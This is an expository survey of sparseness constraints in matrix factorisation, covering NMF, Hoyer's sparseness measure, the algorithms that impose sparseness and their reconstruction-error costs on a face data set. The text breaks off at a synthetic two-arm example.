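# Sparseness constraints in matrix factorisation: parts-based and global features, and which are easier to interpret

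## Features, coefficients and sparseness: the basic ideas

Matrix factorisation is a family of methods for describing a large table of data with a small number of learned features. Each item in the table (a photograph, a document, a patient) becomes a weighted sum of the same few features. Nobody names the features in advance, so the analyst has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Features learned from photographs of faces may look like an eye, a nose or a mouth, or like ghostly whole faces, depending partly on the constraints the analyst chooses. One such constraint is sparseness, which requires a feature, or the set of weights on it, to have few nonzero entries. Researchers commonly defend it by saying that sparse results are easier to interpret. This defence conflates several properties of a feature, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

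### A face data set as a product of two matrices

*The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) uses 2,429 greyscale photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, as an illustration. Each photograph is a list of 361 brightness values. These lists form the columns of a matrix V with 361 rows and 2,429 columns, where the entry in row i and column j is the brightness of pixel i in face j.

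A factorisation approximates V by the product of two smaller matrices:

V ≈ WH

W has 361 rows and M columns, where M is the number of components, which the analyst chooses. Each column of W is a basis vector, that is, one learned feature. It has a value for every pixel, so you can print it as a picture, and for image data the usual name is therefore basis image. H has M rows and 2,429 columns. Its entries are the coefficients, and column j lists how much of each feature goes into face j:

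face j ≈ h₁ⱼ × (feature 1) + h₂ⱼ × (feature 2) + … + h_Mⱼ × (feature M)

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, describes the basis vectors, or features, as the "building blocks" of the data. Every face combines the same features in different amounts. Gillis uses 49 features, so W and H together contain 136,710 numbers, less than a sixth of the 876,869 in V. With so few features, each has to capture something that recurs across many faces.

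The analyst looks for the W and H that make the reconstruction error small, most often the sum of squared differences between the entries of V and those of WH. Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generalized Low Rank Models* that replacing W by WG and H by G⁻¹H, for any invertible M×M matrix G, leaves the product unchanged, so infinitely many sets of features rebuild the faces equally well. Constraints on W and H narrow the choice, which is why methods that share one equation can produce such different features.

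### PCA, vector quantisation and NMF

Three old and widely used methods fit this scheme, and they differ only in what they permit in the two factors.

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the features orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. It also ranks the features by how much of the variation among the faces they capture. Analysts usually subtract the average face first, so the features describe departures from it. Entries of W and H may have either sign, so one feature may add 30 units of brightness to a pixel while another takes 25 away, and the face shows only the difference. You cannot tell what a feature contributes to the finished picture without knowing what the others cancel. PCA features also tend to be global, meaning that each typically involves all the original variables. Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach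 (2009), in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, count this among the method's main shortcomings.

Vector quantisation (VQ), which most people know as k-means clustering, severely constrains the coefficients but leaves the features unconstrained. Each column of H contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so exactly one feature represents each face. The feature that minimises the squared error for a group of faces is their average. Because this average is itself a whole face, VQ features are global, and each is a prototype that resembles a typical face. With 49 features, VQ can produce only 49 different faces.

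Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows many features per face but forbids negative entries in both W and H, so features can only be added, never subtracted. Gillis traces the method to 1994 and the wide interest in it to 1999, when it yielded features resembling parts of faces. The usual intuition is that a face is the sum of its parts, and nobody builds one by subtraction. A more concrete explanation is that non-negativity tends to produce zeros. Suppose the factorisation is exact and pixel i is completely black, with value zero, in face j. The features' contributions to that pixel are all non-negative and add up to zero, so each of them is zero. Any feature that face j uses must therefore be zero at pixel i. When the fit is only approximate, the effect is similar but weaker. Gillis shows more generally that at any stationary point of the error, each entry of W and H either is zero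 or can be changed slightly without altering the error to first order. One should expect a good number of entries to be zero.

NMF tends to give sparse factors even without an explicit sparseness constraint. Hoyer calls this sparseness "somewhat of a side-effect", but plain NMF has no setting to control how sparse the factors are.

Udell and colleagues describe a constraint that lets each item use at most s features. With s = 1 and the coefficient fixed at 1, this is VQ. With s = 1 and a free coefficient, each face is a brighter or dimmer copy of one prototype. Larger values of s let features combine. Sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, applies a softer version of the same idea, usually a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The number of features, M, is often very large and may exceed both the number of pixels and the number of items. Such a dictionary no longer compresses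 the table in the way that 49 basis images do, but each item needs only a few of its features.

### Hoyer's measure of sparseness

To set sparseness at a chosen level one needs a number for it. Hoyer uses

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

where x is any vector with n entries, for instance one basis image. The fraction inside the numerator does the work. It divides the sum of the absolute values by the square root of the sum of squares. If only one entry differs from zero, the two quantities are equal and the fraction is 1. If all n entries have the same size, the fraction is √n, the largest value it can take. The rest of the formula stretches this range so that a single non-zero entry scores 1 and a perfectly even vector scores 0.

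For a 19×19 image, n is 361 and √n is 19. Suppose k pixels have the same brightness b and the rest are zero. The sum is kb and the square root of the sum of squares is b√k, so their ratio is √k for any b. The measure is then (19 − √k) / 18.

| Equally bright pixels (k) | Share of the image | Sparseness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| about 8 | 2% | 0.9 |
| about 21 | 6% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 28% | 0.5 |
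| about 237 | 66% | 0.2 |
| 361 | 100% | 0 |

Because of the square root, the score is not proportional to the share of blank pixels. An image that scores 0.5 is 72% blank, and one with half its pixels blank scores only about 0.31. The score also depends slightly on image size. On a 100×100 image, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about 433 non-blank pixels, or 4.3%, compared with 5.9% on the smaller image.

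The pixels in real features are not equally bright, so the score depends on more than the size of the support (the set of nonzero entries). If one pixel in the image with 100 bright pixels becomes ten times brighter than the rest, the support stays the same but sparseness rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If an image has 21 bright pixels and the other 340 each have one hundredth of their brightness, no entry is zero, but the score is still 0.76. Weine, Carbonetto and colleagues (January 2026) have a point when they remark in *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* that Hoyer's formula is "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity", because it responds to a lopsided distribution, with a few large values and many small ones, whether or not the small ones are zero.

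They still use it because multiplying a vector by a constant leaves its score unchanged. This property is almost indispensable in a factorisation, because doubling every value in a feature and halving its coefficients leaves WH the same. A measure that depended on overall size, such as the plain sum of the entries, would change even though the description of the faces had not.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures, including Hoyer's, against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the economics of inequality by treating a vector's entries like people's wealth. For example, moving some weight from a large entry to a small one should lower the score, and appending a zero should raise it. Counting the non-zero entries does badly, since a speck of noise counts as much as the brightest pixel. Only the Gini index, the economists' measure of unequal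 wealth, meets all six criteria. Hoyer's measure fails one, that joining a vector to an exact copy of itself should leave the score unchanged, but Hurley and Rickard note that this failure is harmless when all the vectors have the same length. The two measures give quite different values for the same image, so a sparseness figure means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. When all the non-blank pixels are equally bright, the Gini index is the fraction of the image that is blank, and the features that Hoyer's formula scores at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have Gini indices of 0.94, 0.72 and 0.34.

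### Sparse, local, a true part, readable

Hoyer's formula depends on the entries only through two sums, so reordering the pixels doesn't change the score. Hurley and Rickard treat this as a basic condition on every measure they consider. A block of pixels three high and seven wide, placed where the mouth is, has a sparseness of 0.8, the same as 21 pixels scattered over the image.

Other common ways of obtaining sparseness have the same limitation. The popular ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error, so larger weights are penalised more. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011), in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, observe that it selects each variable "regardless of its position". It limits how many entries are non-zero but does not constrain the pattern they form.

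Like the sparseness measure, the reconstruction error takes no account of where pixels sit in the image. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of all 2,429 faces by one fixed rule, so that every photograph looks like static. If we shuffle the rows of W the same way, the squared error of any factorisation and the sparseness of every feature stay the same. With or without a sparseness constraint, NMF therefore has the same solutions on the shuffled images as on the faces, except that the features are shuffled too. So when a sparse feature occupies one compact region, it does so because neighbouring pixels in the face photographs tend to lighten and darken together. To guarantee compact regions, an analyst has to build the pixel grid into the constraint. Jenatton and colleagues do this with a penalty on whole strips of the image, which restricts each feature's nonzero pixels to a rectangle or a similar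 convex shape.

Calling a feature "sparse" is therefore different from calling it "local". Sparseness depends only on the feature's list of numbers, while locality also depends on where each number belongs in the image. A feature is local if its support is a compact region.

A third claim, that a feature is a true part, concerns the world as well as the feature. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden use synthetic images to define correctness. A part is a component of the model that generated the images, and a factorisation is correct if it recovers those components. Photographs of people have no such known components. It is not clear, for example, that the mouth alone is a better unit than the mouth and chin, since the two move together when a person speaks.

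Last, a feature may be readable, meaning that a person looking at it can say what it stands for. Readability depends on the viewer as much as on the feature, so no formula applied to W can establish it.

A feature can have some of these properties without the others, in almost every combination. The 21 scattered pixels are sparse but not local, and they do not appear to be readable. A patch of the same size covering one corner of the mouth and some cheek is both sparse and local, but it probably does not correspond to any one part of the face. A block covering the lower two thirds of the face is one compact region with a sparseness of only about 0.2. Light from the left is a real cause of variation among photographs, but a feature for it would cover at least half the image. A VQ prototype is neither sparse nor local, yet it may be perfectly readable if, for example, it looks like a bearded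 man with a high forehead.

Authors use the phrase "parts-based representation" in more than one of these senses, which obscures the differences between them. Hoyer contrasts parts-based features with global ones, so there the term largely means local. Weine and colleagues call a decomposition parts-based if each component individually has a physical or scientific interpretation. This definition suits their data, which include counts of words and gene transcripts, because such data have no image in which a feature could be local. Donoho and Stodden use "parts" to mean the components of the model that generated the data. Evidence that features are parts in one of these senses may not be evidence that they are parts in the other two.

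### Which factor to make sparse

Hoyer's formula accepts any vector, so everything so far about the sparseness of a basis image also applies to a set of coefficients. An analyst can make W sparse, or H, or both. Udell and colleagues explain that sparse features let you understand each feature from a small number of variables, while sparse coefficients let you understand each item from a small number of features. An analyst may want only one of these benefits.

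Hoyer argues that no general rule determines which factor should be sparse, and gives the example of a doctor who studies patterns of disease. Her matrix has a row for each symptom and a column for each patient. The features she hopes to learn are diseases, each with a value for every symptom, and the coefficients show which patients have which diseases. Most diseases are rare, so the coefficients ought to be sparse. But a single disease can cause many symptoms, so she has no reason to want sparse features. Forcing them to be sparse would split a disease with twenty symptoms, whose true feature is a dense vector, into fragments. For a database of images, Hoyer suggests that it may make sense for both factors to be sparse, assuming that a given object appears in few pictures and occupies a small area of each. Faces fit this assumption only loosely, because every face has a mouth, and a mouth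 feature can be rare only if it represents one particular kind of mouth.

Which numbers count as features and which as coefficients depends on how the analyst lays out the table. If the doctor transposes her matrix, putting patients in rows and symptoms in columns, the approximation becomes Vᵀ ≈ HᵀWᵀ and the two factors swap roles. A disease's sparse coefficients across patients become a sparse basis vector. Transposing changes neither the diseases nor, as Gillis notes, the squared error. Papers follow different conventions. Udell and colleagues put examples in rows, so their first factor holds what Hoyer's second factor holds.

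A sparseness constraint on H can also apply to either its rows or its columns. Hoyer constrains the rows. Each row holds one feature's coefficients across the whole collection, so a sparse row means that few faces make much use of that feature. Sparse coding normally constrains the coefficients of one item at a time, which form a column of H in the layout used here, so that each face uses few features. The two constraints can give different results even when they leave the same total number of zeros. With sparse rows alone, for example, an unusual face could draw on all 49 features at once.

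An example from Gillis shows how the choice between a sparse W and a sparse H changes the features. Take four three-pixel images: (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One exact non-negative factorisation uses the first three images as features, so each of those images needs one feature and the fourth is half their sum. Another exact factorisation uses the three single pixels as features, so the first three images need two features each and the fourth needs all three. On Hoyer's scale, the features score 0.43 in the first factorisation and 1 in the second, while the rows of coefficients score 0.66 in the first and 0.27 in the second. Requiring sparse coefficients therefore favours the first factorisation, whose features are complete images, like the prototypes of VQ, while requiring sparse features favours the second, whose features are the smallest possible parts.

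## How sparseness is imposed, step by step

### Plain NMF and the zeros it produces

NMF looks for the W and H, without negative entries, that minimise the squared error

E(W, H) = Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)²

For a fixed W, this error is a convex function of H, so it has no misleading local minima, and the same is true of W for a fixed H. It is not convex in both at once, and no practical algorithm can promise to find the best pair. The usual procedure starts from random positive matrices and alternates between improving H and improving W. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, do this by multiplication:

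H ← H ∘ (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W ∘ (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

Here ∘ and / work entry by entry. For the coefficient of one feature in one face, the numerator measures how well the feature matches the face, by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The denominator measures in the same way how well the feature matches the current reconstruction of that face. If the reconstruction is too dim where the feature is bright, the ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows. No entry can turn negative, because every quantity in the formula is non-negative. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a step size.

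The updates are gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. An ordinary gradient step adds a small multiple of WᵀV − WᵀWH to H. If the multiple for each entry is instead that entry of H divided by the matching entry of WᵀWH, the addition becomes the multiplication above. These steps are not small, so it isn't obvious that they reduce the error. To prove that they never increase it, Lee and Seung construct a simpler function that equals the error at the current H and is at least as large as the error everywhere else. The update moves H to the minimum of this function. The true error there is at most the function's value, which is at most the error at the old H.

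Zeros appear where the best fit would need subtraction. Take a two-pixel image (2, 1) and the features (1, 1) and (0, 1). If coefficients could be negative, twice the first feature minus the second would rebuild the image exactly. Without negative coefficients, the best coefficients are 1.5 and 0, which give (1.5, 1.5). Raising the second coefficient above zero would only brighten the second pixel, which is already too bright. This follows the stationary-point condition from the previous section. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Glineur, 2009) expresses that condition by setting the product of each entry and its gradient to zero.

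The multiplicative updates approach such zeros without reaching them. Near the solution of the two-pixel example, each round multiplies the second coefficient by 1/1.5, or two thirds, so after twenty rounds about 0.03% of it remains. Counting zeros therefore requires a threshold, and Gillis and Glineur count an entry as zero if it is below 0.1% of the largest entry in its column. Some algorithms also stop well short of a stationary point. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) checks for this using the products of entries and gradients. In one of its tests, on a face data set with ten features, two of the ten algorithms left products clearly above zero.

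Gillis and Glineur factorised the same 2,429 faces, again with 49 features, after reversing the brightness scale so that dark pixels had high values. Plain NMF set 56% of the entries of W to zero but only 11% of the entries of H. PCA set no entries to zero in either matrix.

### A penalty on the coefficients

The oldest way of getting more zeros is to charge for every unit of coefficient. Hoyer, in *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002), minimises

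½ Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ

with no negative entries and with every feature held at length 1, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. The constant λ sets the price. At λ = 0 the method is plain NMF.

Hoyer fixes the length of the features because the penalty could otherwise be reduced by rescaling alone. Doubling every feature and halving every coefficient leaves WH unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero without creating any new zeros in H, so the penalty would have no influence on the solution. Earlier work on sparse coding prevented this by fixing the variance of the coefficients.

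Suppose the features have length 1 and do not overlap, and let m be the match between one feature and one face. Without a penalty, the best coefficient is m. With the penalty, it is m − λ, or zero if m is smaller than λ. At λ = 0.3, a feature that matches a face at 0.9 gets the coefficient 0.6, and one that matches it at 0.2 gets zero. The penalty removes weak coefficients, but it also shrinks the strong ones, and the shrinkage increases the error.

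When the features overlap, the penalty also affects which features the method learns. Hoyer built small test images of 3 by 3 pixels from single bars and double bars. A double bar covers six pixels, each of brightness 1. If every feature is scaled to length 1, one double-bar feature reproduces this image with a coefficient of √6 (about 2.4), while two single-bar features need coefficients of √3 each (about 3.5 in total). Both descriptions are equally accurate, so plain NMF does not favour either, but the penalty is lower for the double-bar feature. Penalising the coefficients thus favours features that capture more of an item at once.

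The algorithm needs only a small change to the update of H, which becomes

H ← H ∘ (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH + λ)

The extra λ in the denominator makes every multiplying factor smaller, especially for weak coefficients, where λ is a larger share of the denominator. Hoyer proves that this update never raises the objective. He found no equally simple rule for W because its features must have a fixed length, so he takes an ordinary gradient step, sets any negative entries to zero and rescales each feature to length 1.

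No formula translates λ into a level of sparseness. In the simple case above, the number of zeros depends on how many matches in the data lie below λ. Changing the brightness scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every match by 255, and the same λ then removes almost nothing. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) write in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* that, in general, there is "no direct analytic link" between λ and the number of non-zero coefficients. In practice, the analyst tunes λ. Gillis and Glineur, for example, penalised both factors and started each penalty at 0.1. After every iteration, they raised the penalty by 5% if its factor had too few zeros and lowered it by 5% otherwise.

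### A fixed level of sparseness

Hoyer developed the method he published in 2004 mainly to avoid this trial and error. The analyst chooses a sparseness from 0 to 1 for the features (the columns of W), the coefficients (the rows of H) or both, and the algorithm holds each of those columns or rows at exactly the chosen value.

The procedure, when the constraint falls on W, is as follows.

1. Fill W and H with random positive numbers, and adjust each column of W to the required sparseness.
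2. Take a gradient step on W, which subtracts a small multiple of (WH − V)Hᵀ. This lowers the error but disturbs the sparseness.
3. Replace each column of W by the nearest non-negative vector with the required sparseness and the same length as before.
4. Update H with Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule, and return to step 2.

The software shrinks the gradient step whenever the error after step 3 would otherwise go up. If the constraint applies to H, its rows go through steps 2 and 3 instead, each with its length fixed at 1.

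Step 3 is the new part. Hoyer's measure depends only on a vector's sum and its length, so fixing the length and the sparseness also fixes the sum. For a non-negative vector with n entries,

sum = length × (√n − sparseness × (√n − 1))

The task is then to find the nearest non-negative vector with a given sum and a given length. Vectors with the right sum lie on a plane, vectors with the right length lie on a sphere, and the two meet in a circle (in higher dimensions, a smaller sphere). The centre of the circle is the vector with the right sum whose entries are all equal.

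The vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) has a sparseness of about 0.29, and its entries sum to 1.7. With four entries, √n is 2, so a sparseness of 0.6 and a length of 1 require a sum of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

First, subtract the surplus of 0.3 in equal shares, 0.075 from each entry. The result is (0.725, 0.425, 0.225, 0.025), which has the right sum but is too short. Next, move straight outwards from the centre of the circle, (0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35), until the length is 1. This means stretching every entry's distance from 0.35 by the same factor, which a quadratic equation gives as about 1.38. Entries above 0.35 grow and entries below it shrink:

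(0.87, 0.45, 0.18, −0.10)

The last entry has overshot into negative territory, so the algorithm fixes it at zero for good and repeats the two moves with the other three. They now add up to about 1.50, so each gives up 0.033. The new centre is 1.4/3, about 0.467, and the stretching factor is about 1.20. The result is

(0.91, 0.41, 0.08, 0)

No entry is negative, so the algorithm stops.

The result has only one zero, although its sparseness has doubled. Zeros appear because stretching pushes small entries below zero, not because the constraint requires a particular number of them. The constraint does set a minimum number of non-zero entries. *Block Coordinate Descent for Sparse NMF* (Potluru, Plis and colleagues, 2013) shows that a vector of length 1 with sum k has at least k² of them. In the example k² is 1.96, so at least two entries must be non-zero. For a 19 by 19 image at a sparseness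 of 0.8, the minimum is 22 pixels.

Each repetition fixes at least one more entry at zero, so the projection could in principle need as many repetitions as the vector has entries. Hoyer tested vectors with 2 to 10,000 entries, with starting and target sparseness each ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the hardest case, going from 0.1 to 0.9, never took more than 10 repetitions. Potluru and colleagues later developed a projection that takes time proportional to n log n for a vector with n entries, against n² for Hoyer's at its worst. It sorts the entries and then only has to find where the zeros begin, because larger inputs always receive larger outputs. Their full algorithm also updates one feature at a time rather than the whole matrix, and on a set of 400 larger face images it ran about ten times as fast as Hoyer's.

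Requiring a minimum sparseness also makes the optimisation harder because the search for W with H held fixed, which is convex in plain NMF, no longer is. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfectly sparse, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is perfectly even. Heiler and Schnörr (2006), in *Learning Sparse Representations by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization and Sequential Cone Programming*, use the fact that vectors with at most a given sparseness form a cone around the even vector. Standard software minimises squared error over such cones efficiently. Keeping the sparseness between two limits means staying inside a wide cone and outside a narrow one. Only the requirement to stay outside the narrow cone destroys convexity, so their faster algorithm first ignores it. If a vector lands inside the narrow cone, the algorithm moves it to the cone's surface, places a plane tangent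 to the surface at that point, and solves again with the vector confined to the outer side of the plane. It repeats this, shifting the planes, until the error stops falling.

In rare cases this method oscillates as it alternates between W and H. Heiler and Schnörr give a slower method that always converges. Theirs also accepts a range of sparseness instead of one exact value, which is useful in practice because an exact value forces the same sparseness on every feature, whether it represents something large or small. Potluru and colleagues, working with face images, keep the sparseness of about half the features between 0.2 and 0.4 and fix the rest at 0.7.

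Which approach is faster remains unclear. Heiler and Schnörr's faster algorithm took between about one fiftieth and one half as long as Hoyer's code on the 2,429 faces, depending on the sparseness, though they warn that the two programs use different stopping criteria. Potluru and colleagues found Hoyer's method more than ten times faster than Heiler and Schnörr's on a small synthetic data set that Heiler and Schnörr had supplied.

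### Features that do not overlap

Another family of methods obtains sparse features by discouraging overlap. Li, Hou, Zhang and Cheng introduced local NMF in 2001. It minimises

D(V‖WH) + α Σ (w_a · w_b) − β Σ ‖h_a‖²

The first term, D, is the sum of V log(V/WH) − V + WH over all entries, an alternative to the squared error that Lee and Seung also treat. The second term sums w_a · w_b, the match between features a and b, over all pairs. The third term, where h_a is the row of coefficients for feature a, rewards features used heavily across the collection. The positive constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

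The second term produces sparseness because the features are non-negative. The match between two features is a sum of products, one per pixel. Since no product is negative, the sum is zero only if every product is zero. Two non-negative features are therefore orthogonal only if at least one of them is zero at each pixel. PCA features can overlap and still be orthogonal because they can have negative values. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal although both fill the whole image.

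Complete orthogonality would be a very strict constraint, because each pixel could belong to at most one feature. Forty-nine features would have to divide 361 pixels among them, about seven each, and a feature with seven equally bright pixels has a sparseness of roughly 0.9. The method would then sort pixels into groups, much as vector quantisation sorts faces into groups. Local NMF only penalises overlap, so its features may still share some pixels.

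The sum over pairs also includes each feature paired with itself, and these pairs work against sparseness. Li and colleagues scale every feature so that its entries add up to 1, and such a feature's match with itself is smallest when its entries are all equal. Only the pairs of different features push towards sparseness. Hoyer objects that the method offers no way to set the sparseness explicitly.

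Gillis and Glineur reduce overlap with a different rule, which they call underapproximation. No entry of WH may exceed the corresponding entry of V. Any feature used to reconstruct a face must then be zero wherever the face is zero, which plain NMF guarantees only when the fit is exact. They prove that, for each feature, the share of zeros in the feature plus the share of zeros in its coefficients is at least the share of zeros in V. The guarantee is therefore strongest for data that already contain many zeros. The rule has no setting for the degree of sparseness, and because WH may not exceed V, nearly all the reconstruction errors have the same sign.

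### Smoothing the middle: non-smooth NMF

Penalising or constraining both factors at once can work badly, because each has to make up for what the other has lost. Gillis and Glineur imposed a level on only one factor when they ran Hoyer's program, since it gave poor results with both. Pascual-Montano, Carazo and colleagues designed *Nonsmooth Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2006) to make both factors sparse with a single setting. They place a fixed matrix S between the factors:

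V ≈ WSH, with S = (1 − θ)I + (θ/M)J

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and J is an M by M matrix filled with ones. The analyst chooses θ between 0 and 1. Multiplying a vector by S moves each entry a fraction θ of the way towards the average of the entries. With four features and θ = 0.5, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) become (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), and their sparseness falls from 1 to 0.49.

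Adding a smoothing step makes the learned factors sparser because they have to compensate for it. Faces differ, so the smoothed coefficients SH must be uneven for WSH to fit them, and H must be even more uneven. Grouping the product as (WS)H shows the same effect on the features. Each column of WS blends one feature with the average of all features, and these blends can differ enough to fit the data only if the features overlap little. At θ = 0 the method is plain NMF. At θ = 1 all the blends are identical, and the model can produce only brighter and dimmer copies of one picture. As with λ, no formula links θ to a level of sparseness.

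### Signed features: sparse PCA

Sparseness does not require non-negativity. Sparse PCA keeps entries of either sign and imposes zeros by other means. Researchers have proposed several versions, some with orthogonal features and some without. In the version of Mairal and colleagues, the features need not be orthogonal, and the method minimises

½ Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|

subject, for every feature w, to

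Σwᵢ² + γ Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1

Statisticians call this combination of squares and absolute values an elastic net. The constant γ controls how sparse the features are, and λ controls how sparse the coefficients are.

The constraint limits the length of a spread-out feature more than that of a concentrated one. With γ set to 1, a feature with a single non-zero entry can have a length of up to 0.62, but one spread evenly over 100 pixels can reach only 0.10. To contribute as much to a picture, the spread-out feature needs a coefficient about six times as large, and λ penalises large coefficients. Neither setting fixes a level of sparseness directly, and the two work only together. If λ were zero, the coefficients could grow freely to make up for any shrinking of the features, and γ would have no effect.

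Both parts of the budget are necessary. Mairal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that constraining absolute values alone leads to trivial solutions when the number of features is large enough. Their algorithm enforces the constraint much as Hoyer's does, by improving one feature at a time and then moving it to the nearest vector within the budget. It also reads the data one item or a small batch at a time, so it can handle millions of items. Requiring every entry to be non-negative gives a sparse form of NMF. Without that requirement, features can still cancel wherever their supports overlap, but there is less cancellation to untangle at pixels that few features cover.

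### Keeping only the largest entries

The most direct method is to delete small entries. Gavin, Gadepally and Kepner (2015), in *Enforced Sparse Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, begin with a fast algorithm that solves for one factor by ordinary least squares, ignoring signs, and then sets the negative entries to zero. They add a step that sorts the remaining entries and keeps only the t largest in the matrix. They then do the same for the other factor, and repeat. The analyst controls the number of non-zero entries exactly, which matters when the matrices are too large to store in full. They give no proof that the method converges, but in their tests it usually did, and faster when fewer entries were kept.

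A single limit on the non-zero entries in a whole matrix can leave them unevenly divided among the features. Gavin and colleagues factorised 12,439 Wikipedia pages into five topics and allowed 50 non-zero entries in the word-by-topic matrix. One topic kept only the word "league", rather than an even share of ten words. When both factors had to be very sparse, all the non-zero entries could end up in one column. The scaling freedom of WH probably contributes, since a feature with large entries and small coefficients will keep more non-zero entries than one with the reverse. Hoyer's method avoids the problem because his measure applies to each feature separately and ignores scale.

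A limit per item also avoids it. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes methods that limit each column of H to at most k non-zero entries, so that no face uses more than k features, and find the best such column exactly. According to *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (2020), Cohen and Gillis did this in 2019 by trying every combination of k features. With 10 features and k = 3, there are 120 combinations for each item. With 49 features and k = 5, there are about 1.9 million, so a search that rules out whole groups of combinations at once becomes worthwhile.

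### The cost in reconstruction error

Restricting W and H further cannot lower the smallest achievable error. With the smoothing matrix S, for example, SH has no negative entries, so every factorisation WSH is also an ordinary non-negative one that plain NMF could have found. PCA attains the lowest squared error for a given number of features. How much error each method adds has to be measured.

Gillis and Glineur give the most direct comparison, on the 2,429 faces with 49 features. They report the length of the error as a percentage of the length of the data and keep the best of ten runs for each method. The error was 7.43% for PCA and 8.12% for plain NMF. Penalising both factors until 74% of W was zero raised it to 8.68%. Hoyer's method gave 9.33%, with 69% of W at zero.

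Sparseness accounts for only part of the gap between the last two. When Gillis and Glineur ran Hoyer's method at an average feature sparseness of 0.64 on his scale, almost the same as plain NMF's 0.66, the error was 8.83%, 0.7 points higher than plain NMF's. Something other than average sparseness must explain this rise. Possible explanations are the requirement that every feature have the same sparseness and slow optimisation, since Hoyer's program may not have finished even with about three times the computing time of the others. Raising the sparseness from 0.64 to 0.73 added another 0.5 points, close to the increase the penalty caused for a similar change.

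A second measurement separates the error caused by the zeros from the error caused by the method that put them there. Gillis and Glineur kept each solution's zeros in place and readjusted all the other entries only to reduce the error. The penalty method's error fell from 8.68% to 8.44%, as expected once its coefficients no longer had to shrink, and that of Hoyer's method fell from 9.33% to 8.78%. Underapproximation's error fell from 12.45% to 8.76%, so most of its large error came from the ban on overshooting. After this correction, solutions with roughly 70 to 75% of the features' entries at zero had errors between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points higher than plain NMF.

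Sparse coefficients increase the error more than sparse features do. When Gillis and Glineur tuned the penalties to make half of each factor zero, the error was 10.23%, or 9.49% after readjustment. The features were slightly less sparse than those of plain NMF, so the rise must come from the coefficients. Plain NMF produces few zeros in the coefficient matrix H on these faces, so a sparseness constraint on H moves the factorisation much further from the unconstrained solution.

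In a test on the same faces, Heiler and Schnörr kept W and H equally sparse and raised the sparseness of both in steps. Their error measure, which is not a percentage, stayed between 0.17 and 0.19 up to a sparseness of 0.4, then rose to 0.43 at 0.5, 0.89 at 0.7 and 1.07 at 0.9. Because they changed both factors together, the test can't show which one caused the rise, but Gillis and Glineur's results suggest it was the coefficients.

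The percentages in the table come from Gillis and Glineur's test, before readjustment.

| Method | Factor made sparse | Is the level set directly? | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain NMF | Neither by design | No | 8.1%, with 56% of W zero |
| Penalty on the sum of entries | H in non-negative sparse coding; W too in Gillis and Glineur's version | No, through λ | 8.7%, with 74% of W zero (both factors penalised) |
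| Hoyer's fixed sparseness | W, H or both | Yes, for each feature | 9.3%, with 69% of W zero |
| Local NMF | W | No | No lower than plain NMF on the same error measure |
| Underapproximation | Both, depending on the zeros in V | No | 12.5%, with 74% of W zero |
| Non-smooth NMF | Both | No, through θ | No lower than plain NMF |
| Sparse PCA | W and H | No, through γ and λ | No lower than PCA |
| Keeping the t largest entries | W, H or both | Yes, as a count for the whole matrix | Consistently higher than the same algorithm without the limit |
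| At most k features per item | H | Yes, as a count for each item | No lower than plain NMF |

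## What theory and synthetic data say about recovering true parts

Reconstruction error cannot show whether a method has found true parts, so a test needs images whose parts somebody chose in advance.

### Two arms and four images

Take a stick figure whose left and right arms can each point up or down. Each arm has one pixel for each position, with value 1 when the arm is there and 0 when it is not. Four images cover every combination:

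| Pixel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left arm up | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left arm down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right arm up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right arm down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the matrix V. With M = 4, one exact factorisation uses the four single pixels as features. W is then the identity matrix, H equals V, and each image is the sum of two features, one per arm. Another exact factorisation uses the four complete images as features. W then equals V, H is the identity matrix, and each image needs only one feature, its own prototype.

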